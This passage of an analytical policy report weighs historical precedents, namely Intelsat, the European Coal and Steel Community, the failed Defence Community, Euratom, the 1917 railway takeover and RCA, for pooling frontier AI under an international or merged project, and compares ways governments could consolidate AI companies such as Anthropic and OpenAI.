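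Fibre-optic cables took much of the remaining telephone traffic in the 1990s, and Intelsat had to cut its prices to compete in rich countries. Its rules forbade charging some customers more than others, so it had to cut prices in poor countries too. The rich members lost interest in owning it. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less need to impress other countries, and in 2001 the members privatised Intelsat.

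Intelsat kept gaining members while losing its monopoly. Shifflet (1985), in *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between COMSAT and INTELSAT*, counts 19 member countries in 1964 and 109 in 1983. According to GAO, COMSAT's investment share had dropped to 19 per cent by 1996, though it was still the largest. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that a shared AI project still controls what it was set up to control.

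### How far the precedent reaches

Intelsat shows that a country with a clear technological lead can be willing to share formal control. It also shows that a small group can agree on detailed voting rules within months if it leaves the hardest questions for later. Both points support the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal, but much less money was at stake in Intelsat. Hadshar puts COMSAT's $200 million share sale at about $2 billion in today's money. The $1 trillion training run that Forethought expects by the end of the decade would cost 500 times as much.

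The founders also had no existing industry to take over. AT&T had plans and experimental satellites but no commercial network, and as a carrier it could buy shares in COMSAT. Intelsat's monopoly covered owning and operating the satellites, while private manufacturers gained a customer and still competed to build them. In the 1960s, nobody in the West could put a commercial communications satellite into orbit without the American government's help. But an AI monopoly would have to stop companies from doing something that already earns them billions of dollars, and those companies own most of the chips.

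The agreement nearly failed over military use. In early 1964 the Defense Department wanted to share COMSAT's satellites, possibly taking half of their capacity. European officials called this a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join such a system. An adviser to President Johnson warned that it would make American talk of a peaceful global system look hypocritical. By 1967 the United States had a separate defence network, and the permanent treaty later barred Intelsat from providing specialised services for military purposes.

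Military and civilian satellites could be separated because they are different objects, whereas the same AI model can write software for a hospital and find weaknesses in another country's power grid. Hadshar suggests giving only a few founding members full access to the technology, and hopes that AI may help to monitor how members use it. Restricting access would leave most partners depending on the founders' good behaviour, and the monitoring would have to work before the partners could trust it.

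Satellites also gave the United States no way to overpower its partners. If it had broken its promises, Europeans would have resented it and paid high prices for telephone calls, but they could have kept laying cables. A government that controlled superintelligence might be able to ignore or coerce everyone else, including its fellow shareholders, whose votes would then matter only if it chose to respect them.

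This difference matters most for the interim agreement, the part of Intelsat that AI planners most want to copy. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and wait for a better bargaining position, while the United States was trading away influence it expected to lose anyway. Hadshar concedes that Washington may be less willing to make this trade if it expects its dominance in AI to grow. It could still sign an interim agreement, since it would give up little by signing. But if its lead had grown by the time talks on a permanent treaty began, it could let them fail, and the temporary terms would stay in force under a clause like Intelsat's.

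## What do the European coal, steel and atomic communities show about pooling among rivals?

Intelsat's founders were already friendly with the United States, so their agreement is weak evidence of what rivals would accept. The European Coal and Steel Community is better evidence because France and Germany, which had fought three wars since 1870, agreed in April 1951 to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them. The same six countries then tried to merge their armies but failed. They also agreed to pool their nuclear energy, but mostly didn't do so in practice.

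Companies in the Coal and Steel Community kept their owners and kept producing for themselves, under an authority that set rules for all of them, so the Community was never a monopoly. It is a precedent for rivals accepting a common authority over a strategic industry, but not for merging competitors into one producer.

### Why France offered to share

Armies needed steel for guns, tanks, ships and railways, and steelmakers needed coke, a fuel made from certain kinds of coal. Germany had plenty of this coal in the Ruhr valley, while France had iron ore in Lorraine but not enough coke to smelt it. According to Poelmans's *Changes in the Structure of Coal and Steel Industries under the ECSC*, the main aim of the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) was to keep West German coal and steel below their prewar capacity, which many people thought had helped to cause the Second World War.

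The Western Allies first tried to control the Ruhr without German consent. CVCE's *The Ruhr question* describes the International Authority for the Ruhr, which began work in September 1949 and divided the region's coal, coke and steel between German customers and exports. At first a British officer represented Germany. German delegates could attend from November, but they didn't feel like equals. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, wanted full membership and wanted the authority to also cover French, Belgian and Luxembourg industrial regions.

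France expected to lose much of its control over Germany anyway. Jean Monnet, head of the French planning commission, explained why in a memorandum of 3 May 1950, summarised in *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan* (Acheson, 1950). He predicted that the Germans would ask to raise their steel capacity to 14 million tons, France would object, and the United States would make France give way. German companies would then sell steel cheaply abroad, France would protect its own industry, and the prewar cartels would return. Monnet proposed replacing the controls on Germany alone with an authority over both countries. France would exchange a power it expected to lose for a weaker one that might last, and it would also have to obey the new authority.

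Monnet worked fast and in secret. Only a few ministers knew of the plan before the cabinet approved it, and nobody consulted the steel industry. Robert Schuman, the foreign minister, announced the plan on 9 May 1950. The European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* records his promise that pooling would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Adenauer declared his support almost at once.

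France had not told Britain either. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, complained two days later that the announcement had embarrassed him in Parliament, according to the *Record of conversations between Mr. Bevin, Mr. Acheson and Mr. Schuman* (1950). In June Britain refused to join the negotiations because France wanted participants to accept the principle of a supranational authority first. Britain did not enter the Community until 1973, along with the other European institutions, and a frontier AI monopoly could not leave a major producer outside for 23 years.

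### How Germany and France reached a deal

Monnet hoped to have a treaty by the end of June 1950, according to a French diplomat's memoirs cited in *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (1996). The negotiations lasted until April 1951. The Korean War broke out in June 1950, and by September the United States wanted West Germany to rearm. Le Monde judged in a headline that month, cited in the same study, that rearmament had strengthened Germany's position and that the plan now depended on Germany. The delay helped West Germany because its power was growing, and delay could help a rising power in negotiations over AI in the same way.

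By March 1951 two of the main disputes were over how much coal German steel companies could own and whether to abolish the central agency that sold German coal, according to the British Cabinet's *Organisation of the German Coal, Iron and Steel Industries* (1951). Monnet wanted to break up these concentrations, but he needed help from John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany. The Western Allies still had occupation powers there, so McCloy could put pressure on Adenauer that Monnet could not. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* describes the Community as originally a bargain between West Germany and the United States.

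Some Germans thought the plan was a bad deal. In a conversation reported to the US State Department (1951), the opposition leader Kurt Schumacher dismissed talk of equality. He saw the plan as a French attempt to control German industry with American help.

But each government got something it wanted. France got access to German coal on the same terms as German steelmakers. West Germany got as many seats as France in the Community's assembly, and the Ruhr authority closed in May 1952. Italy and Belgium won five years of protection for their weaker industries, according to Alter and Steinberg's *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (2007). The Dutch distrusted Monnet's independent planners and got a council of national ministers to restrain them. The High Authority began work in August 1952, 27 months after Schuman's announcement, with Monnet as its president.

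### Strong powers with a catch

CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) shows how much authority the governments formally gave up. The High Authority had nine members, no more than two from any country, who could not take instructions from governments. Their majority decisions bound companies directly. They could tax coal and steel production at up to 1 per cent without anyone's approval, so no government could cut off their funding. The assembly could dismiss them all by a two-thirds vote.

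The High Authority could set maximum prices after consulting the governments, and minimum prices in a crisis. It could ban cartels, block mergers and fine companies that disobeyed. Its power over investment was weaker. It could demand to see a company's investment plans, and if a plan depended on illegal subsidies, it could forbid the company to use outside money, but the company could still go ahead with its own funds.

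The High Authority had more power in a serious shortage of coal and steel than in a glut. In a serious shortage, it could propose measures unless all six governments voted to stop it. If they could not agree unanimously on how to share the supply, it would divide the supply among the countries itself. In a glut, it needed the governments' consent to impose production quotas. That normally meant four of the six votes, including France's or West Germany's, since only those two each produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel. A proposal could also pass on a tie, after a second reading, but only if France and West Germany both supported it.

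The founders had expected a shortage, but by 1959 mines were producing more coal than they could sell. The High Authority asked the ministers to declare a "manifest crisis" so that it could impose quotas. Laybourn (1959), in *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, reported the refusal for Le Monde. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted in favour, but the proposal failed because the two countries whose support could have turned a tie into approval both voted against it. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* describes all six countries as opposed to direct intervention, but Alter and Steinberg also report a three–three split, which is probably how the vote went.

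The opponents had different reasons. West Germany preferred tariffs on American coal, while Italy wanted to keep buying it cheaply, according to Time's *Western Europe Old Habits*. The French argued that quotas would help Belgium by "exporting unemployment into France". Belgium, which had hinted that it would cut its coal market off from the others, got some temporary aid. The French minister insisted that France had merely refused the High Authority new powers, according to the Le Monde report reproduced by CVCE (1997). But the treaty had provided for production quotas since 1951.

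A frontier AI monopoly might need emergency powers too, for example to halt a training run that its safety staff thought was dangerous. If the halt needed the consent of the countries with the most to lose from it, they could refuse, as France and West Germany did. The shortage rule would be safer, because the halt would go ahead unless every government opposed it, but it would be much harder to persuade the United States or China to sign a treaty containing that rule.

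### What the Community achieved

Alter and Steinberg call the Coal and Steel Community "mainly a paper tiger". The French government broke the treaty by continuing to control domestic steel prices, and by 1958 West Germany had given up breaking up its big steel companies. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that companies ignored its price rules more often than they followed them. Unable to make many of them comply, it let companies depart from their published prices by up to 2.5 per cent. French and Italian steel producers challenged this concession in the Community's court, which ruled it illegal.

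This was partly because the original problem disappeared. Cheap American coal and falling transport costs made German coke less important to France, so governments had little reason to enforce rules meant for a shortage. The Community's strongest power, to ration coal and steel, was never properly tested. Advanced AI chips have been scarce for years, so a body that allocated them might be busier, and its members might care more about keeping it.

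The Community eventually used its crisis powers in 1981, when governments approved compulsory quotas on about 80 per cent of steel products after seven years of falling demand. Alter and Steinberg give several reasons for the change. Governments now agreed that Europe had too many steelworks, and their expensive national rescues had failed. They could also blame European officials for the closures. And the treaty would expire in 2002, so any powers they granted would be temporary. Even then, national governments went on rescuing their own companies, and compliance was poor.

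The historian John Gillingham, whom Alter and Steinberg quote, judged that the Community had little economic effect. But he credited the Schuman Plan with ending the contest for control of heavy industry that had wrecked earlier attempts to reorganise Europe. Both judgments can be right because France wanted reassurance about Germany more than it wanted an efficient steel market. A weak authority could provide some reassurance as long as Germany did not want to rearm against France.

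The Coal and Steel Community did not make war materially impossible. The mines and steelworks stayed on each country's territory, and its government could have retaken control of them within a week. American troops in Germany and a common fear of the Soviet Union probably did more to keep the peace. An AI agreement that left data centres and model weights in each country would have the same weakness, because a government that broke away could start using them immediately.

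### An army that France proposed and then rejected

In October 1950, during the coal and steel talks, the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army. The United States wanted German soldiers to help defend Western Europe, and France wanted to avoid a separate German army. In May 1952, the six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, which would have put most of their forces in Europe under common institutions, with a common budget.

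France soon had doubts. McCloy (1952) told Washington that the European army was a French idea, but that the French had "never fully accepted its full implications". The plan would have absorbed much of France's own army as well as Germany's, and Britain would not join to balance the Germans. American officials pushed hard for the treaty, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if it failed. Four of the other five members had already ratified it, but the French National Assembly rejected it in August 1954 by 319 votes to 264.

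The Defence Community had the same members as the Coal and Steel Community, the same defeated country and the same American backing, so these were not enough to make pooling work. It probably failed because France had much more to give up. France could share authority over steelworks and still defend itself, but it was less willing to share command of its army. It also had another way to rearm Germany safely, because West Germany could join NATO, where the United States would be the strongest member. West Germany joined nine months after the Defence Community failed.

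### Euratom owned the material but did not control it

The six tried again with nuclear energy. The Euratom treaty, which they signed in March 1957, made the new Community the legal owner of "special fissile materials", meaning plutonium and enriched uranium. A supply agency had first claim on nuclear materials produced in member countries, and only the agency could sign contracts to supply them. On paper, this was a regional version of the global ownership that the Baruch Plan had proposed.

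Exceptions removed most of Euratom's control. Anyone who had lawfully obtained fissile material could use it freely, subject to inspection, and Euratom neither owned nor inspected material for defence. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, had assured his parliament in 1956 that Euratom would not stop France from building nuclear weapons, and France tested its first bomb in February 1960. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make such weapons on its territory, so the two countries were not equals in nuclear matters.

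Governments also kept running their own civilian programmes and backing rival reactor designs. Uranium turned out to be plentiful, so buyers had little need for an agency to share it out. They usually negotiated their own contracts and sent them to the agency to conclude. France sometimes bypassed the agency altogether, and in 1971 the European Court of Justice ruled that this had broken the treaty.

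Euratom still exists, and its inspectors check civilian nuclear material. Its only member to leave is Britain, which left both Euratom and the EU in 2020. Euratom has been useful for almost 70 years but has never controlled its members' nuclear industries. An AI monopoly could likewise last and be useful without controlling its members' AI industries if a treaty declared all frontier model weights to be common property but let governments hold copies and exempted military use, which is harder to separate from civilian use in AI than in nuclear energy.

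### Would the conditions hold for the United States and China?

Four conditions helped the Coal and Steel Community start. One party had recently lost a war, an outside power guaranteed the deal, the partners' capabilities were close enough for each to need the other, and there was an economic gain to share. The three European cases involved the same countries within seven years, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

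| Condition | Coal and steel, 1951 | Defence, 1952–54 | Euratom, 1957 | United States and China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent defeat of one party | Yes | Yes | Less important by then | No |
| Outside guarantor | United States, with occupation powers | United States | United States, as supplier and military protector | None |
| Comparable capabilities | Roughly | No, West Germany had no army | No, France was well ahead | Close in models, far apart in compute |
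| Divisible economic gain | Coal, markets and aid | Little | Fuel and research money | Large, but tied to military power |
| Result | Working authority, weak enforcement | Rejected | Ownership without control | |

Neither the United States nor China has been defeated and occupied, so neither would accept a common authority to escape occupation, as West Germany did. The nearest parallel to the Ruhr authority is the set of American export controls on AI chips, which restrict China and were written without it. The United States could offer to replace them with rules that bound both countries, much as Schuman offered West Germany rules that also bound France. It would be most tempted to do this if it expected the controls to stop working anyway. But China can escape the controls by making its own chips, while West Germany could hardly escape the Ruhr authority by moving its coal and steel industry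 elsewhere.

Equal treatment would probably matter to China as it did to West Germany. MacAskill's plan would not offer this, since China could buy shares but not become a founder. Adenauer objected to joining the Ruhr authority on unequal terms even though his country was under occupation, and China is in a far stronger position to refuse such terms.

In 1951 the United States could put pressure on both sides and protect France if Germany cheated. No outside power could do the same for the United States and China. Europe, Japan and the other chip-making countries could offer inspectors and withhold equipment, but they could not protect either country from the other. Nuclear weapons give both countries some protection against attack, but they would not stop a partner from secretly copying the shared model. The partners would therefore have to rely on inspection for much of the assurance that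 France got from the United States.

The best Chinese AI models are only months behind the American ones, but the United States has far more computing power. A government that expects to pull further ahead has less reason to share. France, by contrast, proposed the coal and steel pool because it expected its position to get worse.

Economic gain is the condition that the United States and China come closest to meeting. They could divide profits, chips and access to models much as the six European countries divided coal. They could not easily divide a decisive military lead, and Europe's governments kept military matters out of their pooling each time, rejecting the common army and exempting defence from Euratom. Western Europe also had a common enemy. The United States and China might have one if both came to fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other.

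### Borrowing the High Authority for compute

A 2026 proposal would apply the Community's way of making decisions to most of the world's frontier computing. States would create an international organisation that gathered advanced chips into a few secure sites and supervised frontier development there. Like the High Authority, its executive would have strong powers and would not take daily instructions from governments, but a parliament could dismiss it. Once the danger had eased, states would get back more of the chips to run approved models, under quotas that took account of population and need.

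The proposal recommends this structure for its speed, on the grounds that the Community rapidly integrated industries in countries that had recently been at war. That account is closer to the treaty's promises than to historians' findings. Monnet's plan did produce an authority in 27 months, but governments then ignored many of its rules and blocked its main attempt to manage a crisis.

The proposal would correct one weakness by letting perhaps 30 per cent of the members switch off a dangerous project remotely, even if the organisation or the largest powers objected. Under a rule like that, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which made up half the membership, could have imposed their choice in 1959. But a minority could also threaten to stop the work unless it got more chips or money. The United States and China would have to accept that risk before the organisation had done anything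 for them.

In place of an outside guarantor, the proposal would let individual states attack the data centres as a last resort. The data centres would be far from cities to limit casualties. West Germany had no army when it joined the Coal and Steel Community, so France could start pooling without relying on such threats. Between two nuclear powers, an attack to enforce the agreement could start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent.

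## Could private AI companies be merged into one supervised entity?

The Coal and Steel Community regulated companies but left them separate. A monopoly on frontier AI would have to merge competing developers into one supervised organisation, a step known as consolidation.

Nearly every route to a monopoly includes merging the private AI companies. After a crisis, governments might ban frontier AI everywhere except in a shared project, but that project would still need researchers and models, and the companies have both. An alliance would hire the companies, as MacAskill suggests, or absorb them at a late stage, as Belfield suggests. A national project is largely a merger of one country's companies. If one country gained a decisive lead, one of its companies would probably hold it, so the government would have to control that company before it could offer anyone a share. The monopoly's founders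 could avoid a merger only if they were willing to build a new laboratory from nothing, or if one developer pulled so far ahead that the rest gave up.

Governments could use seven methods to bring about a merger or at least help one happen. The costs below cover only Anthropic and OpenAI. The speeds are rough guesses because no government has tried most of these methods on an AI company.

| Method | Legal basis in the United States | Likely cost | Speed | Main obstacle |
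|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Company law, with money from Congress | $2.75 trillion, before any premium | A year or more | Price, and owners who refuse to sell |
| Expropriation | A new statute | Similar, without the premium | Days to take control, years to settle the price | Congress, and staff who resign |
| Government equity | The company's consent, or a tax payable in shares | Nothing if donated; half of both is worth about $1.4 trillion | Months | The companies stay separate |
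| Compulsory contracts | Defense Production Act | The price of the work | Weeks, unless a court intervenes | Doubts about how far the Act reaches |
| Antitrust exemption | Act of Congress | Almost nothing | Months | It permits a merger but does not cause one |
| Chip allocation | Defense Production Act | The price of the chips | One or two chip generations | Chips that companies already own |
| Voluntary merger | Shareholder votes and antitrust clearance | No public money if the companies swap shares | About a year | Rivals have little reason to agree |

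### Buying or seizing the companies

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). OpenAI's latest valuation was $1.25 trillion, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Together, these valuations equal about half of the US government's 2025 revenue. Buyers usually pay more than the market price, and a 30 per cent premium would raise the price of buying both companies to nearly $3.6 trillion.

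These prices are also unstable. Anthropic was earlier expected to be valued at $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), and OpenAI had first sought $1.4 trillion. Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) would be harder to buy than Anthropic or OpenAI because they develop AI inside much larger businesses. A government would have to buy the whole business or separate the AI laboratory from it.

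A government could buy AI companies for less if it first banned them from training new models. Much of Anthropic's value comes from what investors expect future models to earn, and a ban would destroy that value. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court ruled that Kansas could outlaw brewing without compensating a brewer whose property had lost most of its value. However, a court might be less sympathetic to a government that banned a business and then entered it. Investors would also fight the ban, and some of them are foreign. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money from investors in the United Arab Emirates.

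Seizing the companies would not save much money compared with buying them, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation, which normally means market value. The president would also need Congress to authorize the seizure. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and in June the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful because no statute allowed it.

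### The railway takeover of 1917

President Wilson did have a statute when he took over the railways, a 1916 act that let the president take control of transport in wartime. The railways first tried to coordinate voluntarily, through a board they set up in April 1917. But laws against pooling traffic limited what they could do, and companies were reluctant to hand business to competitors. By December, loaded freight cars were backed up from the eastern ports. Wilson announced the takeover on 26 December, and it took effect two days later.

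A new agency, the US Railroad Administration, then ran most of the country's railways as one system. It pooled freight cars, shared terminals, cut duplicate passenger trains and ordered standard locomotives. Shareholders kept their companies, and the government paid each railway a yearly rent equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government also raised wages, but fares and freight charges did not rise enough to cover its costs, and it lost more than $1 billion in 26 months.

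The railway unions wanted public ownership to continue, but Congress returned the railways to their owners on 1 March 1920. The law that returned them also required regulators to plan their merger into a small number of systems. Companies were free to ignore the plan and mostly did, and Congress dropped the requirement in 1940. The government had combined the railways within days when it used compulsion, but failed to persuade the companies to combine over the following 20 years.

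Renting AI companies instead of buying them could be more expensive than it looks, because the railway formula, which based rent on average income over three years, would not work for them. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic had had only two consecutive profitable quarters by September, so its three-year average would probably be close to zero or negative. Its owners would demand a rent based on market value instead. At 5 per cent of that value, renting Anthropic and OpenAI would cost about $138 billion a year.

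A temporary takeover of AI companies would also be harder to undo than the temporary takeover of the railways, which got back the same track and stations. If researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI spent two years building a model together, they would know each other's methods, and both companies would claim the model.

### Stakes without control

Public debate about ownership in 2026 has mostly concerned equity stakes. On 5 June President Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The idea came partly from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched it to the administration in early 2025. In April 2026 the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund". Under the plan officials were discussing, OpenAI would donate shares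 to start the fund, so taxpayers would pay nothing.

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of each of the same three companies. Tech Times describes his plan as 50 per cent stakes plus a 50 per cent tax on the companies' stock, but these may be the same measure, since the government could acquire the stakes by collecting the tax in shares. Anthropic was not in talks about giving the government shares. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without certain safeguards.

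Government equity stakes alone would not merge the companies. If the government owned half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, they would still be three companies with separate staff, models and chips, competing with one another. The government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Intel went on competing as before. A majority owner of all three AI companies could order them to merge, but half of the votes is not a majority, and a donated minority stake gives far less control. The government would also profit from the companies it regulates, which could make it less willing to stop a profitable training run.

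Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it is too dangerous to leave to a few rich owners. Nationalisation would not necessarily merge the companies, because a government could own several laboratories and let them compete. The United States has two nuclear weapons design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, and it founded Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a rival.

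Adam Thierer argues against every version of public ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He argues that under either, officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches deserve support, when competition is how people find out which ones work. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. This is a good objection if a government wants better AI products. It has less force against someone who wants a monopoly because they think AI is improving too fast, since they would accept slower innovation.

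### Compulsory contracts and chips

The Defense Production Act might let a president start bringing AI companies into one project without new legislation. According to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the president can compel companies to accept contracts that promote the national defence, and can control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. A president could therefore order several developers to work on one government model and direct chips to that project. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but that people dispute whether it would work in practice without approval from Congress or the courts.

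During the Korean War, officials used the Defense Production Act for large-scale rationing, dividing steel, copper and aluminium between military and civilian manufacturers. The Act also protects a company from being sued for breaking other contracts to comply with it, so Nvidia could delay a customer's order without paying damages.

Neither power would complete a merger. A company under contract would keep its owners and could do its own research with whatever staff and chips remained. Chip allocation would take effect slowly, as in Belfield's plan, and would harm other customers, because hospitals and banks use AI services that run on the same chips. If a president used the Act this way, cloud companies would probably sue within days, and after the steel case the president could not be confident of winning.

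### Permission to cooperate

A private merger would need no public money, but it could break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, as well as mergers that may substantially reduce competition. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes one way around this. A single American company, AGI Corp, sells shares worldwide and buys its competitors. Governments hold rivals back, for example by restricting their access to chips, and the US government agrees not to enforce antitrust law. Official support would let AGI Corp borrow cheaply enough to afford the purchases. Bostrom does not say that one company would be better than several.

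A federal promise not to challenge the merger might not be enough, because state governments and private parties can also sue to stop it. AGI Corp would be safer with an antitrust exemption from Congress. The companies have already asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to slow development together, which is a much smaller step than merging. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed the request. (A moat is business slang for anything that keeps competitors out.) Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies asking for both safety rules and an exemption were sincere.

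Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Within days, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down, which could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

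The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for everything they want to do. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. But even if the law allows joint safety research, that does not mean it allows a merger between two of the three leading developers, which would reduce competition by design.

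### How the Navy got a radio company

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) shows how a government can prompt private companies to consolidate without buying anything. The US Navy had run the country's radio stations during the First World War and wanted to keep them, but Congress would not agree to a government monopoly. In spring 1919 General Electric was about to sell its best long-distance transmitters to the British Marconi company, whose American subsidiary dominated US commercial radio. Two naval officers, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, asked General Electric not to sell, because they did not want a British company to control American communications.

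General Electric would have lost its main customer, so it set up RCA as a new one in October 1919, about six months after the Navy's request. RCA took over American Marconi the next month. Marconi had little choice, since the Navy still held its American stations. RCA's rules limited foreigners to 20 per cent of the shares, and Bullard attended board meetings for the government. By 1921 General Electric, AT&T and Westinghouse had pooled their radio patents with RCA and taken shares in it.

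These companies had good reason to combine because none of them owned enough patents to build a modern radio system alone. Leading AI developers do not need each other in this way because each can already train a frontier model.

The government's support for RCA also proved unreliable. The Justice Department sued RCA and its partners in 1930 for restraining trade, and a 1932 settlement made General Electric and Westinghouse give up their shares in RCA, 13 years after another part of the government had encouraged the arrangement. AI companies that merged at a president's request would want a statute to protect the merger under the next president.

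### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI once promised something close to a voluntary merger. Its 2018 charter committed it to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

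OpenAI's published charter still contained the promise after the company restructured in 2025, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would honour it now. The charter is a statement of principles, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and is ahead. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it stresses safety and had at least drawn level with OpenAI by October 2026, but the two still compete hard. OpenAI could reasonably say that Anthropic is not clearly ahead. Most close races will have no clear leader, so the promise is less likely to apply when competition is intense.

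If Anthropic and OpenAI merged by swapping shares at their latest valuations, Anthropic's shareholders would own about 55 per cent of the new company and OpenAI's about 45 per cent. Each group would argue that its company was about to pull ahead and that it deserved a larger share. In November 2023, after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a merger, but the companies did not merge.

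### Agreeing on limits instead

The companies now propose to coordinate without merging. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing AI development, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because of the Hugging Face hack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators immediately. In November, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that included limits on how fast AI improves itself, but he still rejected a halt.

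According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explained that developers would also put safeguards in place before each step up in ability.

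Limits need a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower figure. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although he admitted that they show competitors where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

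Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but doubted that perplexity could support a limit by itself. Perplexity does not account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Companies could therefore stay under the limit and put more effort into that stage.

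Shared limits would also leave the companies separate. Under Pachocki's plan, each company would adopt the limits individually and keep its own models, and all of them could race up to each limit. In its statement, OpenAI praises competition for helping to prevent a concentration of power, which is an argument against merging. Limits could make a later merger seem unnecessary, but they could also make it easier to negotiate, because the companies would already have let outsiders inspect them and agreed on a common measure.

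### What a merger would gain and lose

A merger would end the race between American companies, so managers could spend longer on safety tests. But the delay would have to be short, as it would under an alliance that excluded China.

A merger would probably make the models easier to protect from theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing model weights, and a government could guard one project more heavily than five. But a single theft would then give the thief the best work of all the merged companies.

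Competition also has safety benefits that a merger would lose. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic searched its own records and found break-ins that it had missed. Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring. When researchers choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says this makes those companies more interested in copying it. He has an obvious interest in this account, but a single employer would feel less pressure of this kind. A merged company might also back one approach to safety that turned out to be wrong.

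Staff could wreck a merger by leaving. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go to Microsoft, and the board agreed to reinstate him within days. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic two years earlier. A ban on projects outside the merged entity would stop researchers from founding another American competitor, but some would retire and others would go abroad.

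Merging laboratories doesn't have to slow them down for long. Google combined its two main AI laboratories in April 2023 and released its first Gemini model that December. Those laboratories already had the same owner, though, and a government project would add security clearances and public procurement rules. If the purpose were to slow AI down, some delay would be welcome, except in safety work.

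The most serious objection is that a merger would concentrate power. Bostrom points out that an American national project would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's population, while anyone with savings could buy shares in AGI Corp. But owning shares would not necessarily give the public control. In his illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. If insiders held 1 per cent of the company in special shares and the public held the rest in ordinary ones, the insiders would have 91 per cent of the votes.

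Hastings-Woodhouse would put a government project under a board of technical experts, which Congress would give legal authority to approve or reject new training runs. Staff could raise safety concerns through a protected channel, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe before each new stage. This plan for supervision is more specific than those in most proposals for nationalisation, but it would work only if the president obeyed the board. With no competing developers left, an overruled board could not point to a safer rival or expect staff to find work at one.

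## Could a national project be opened to other countries once it leads?

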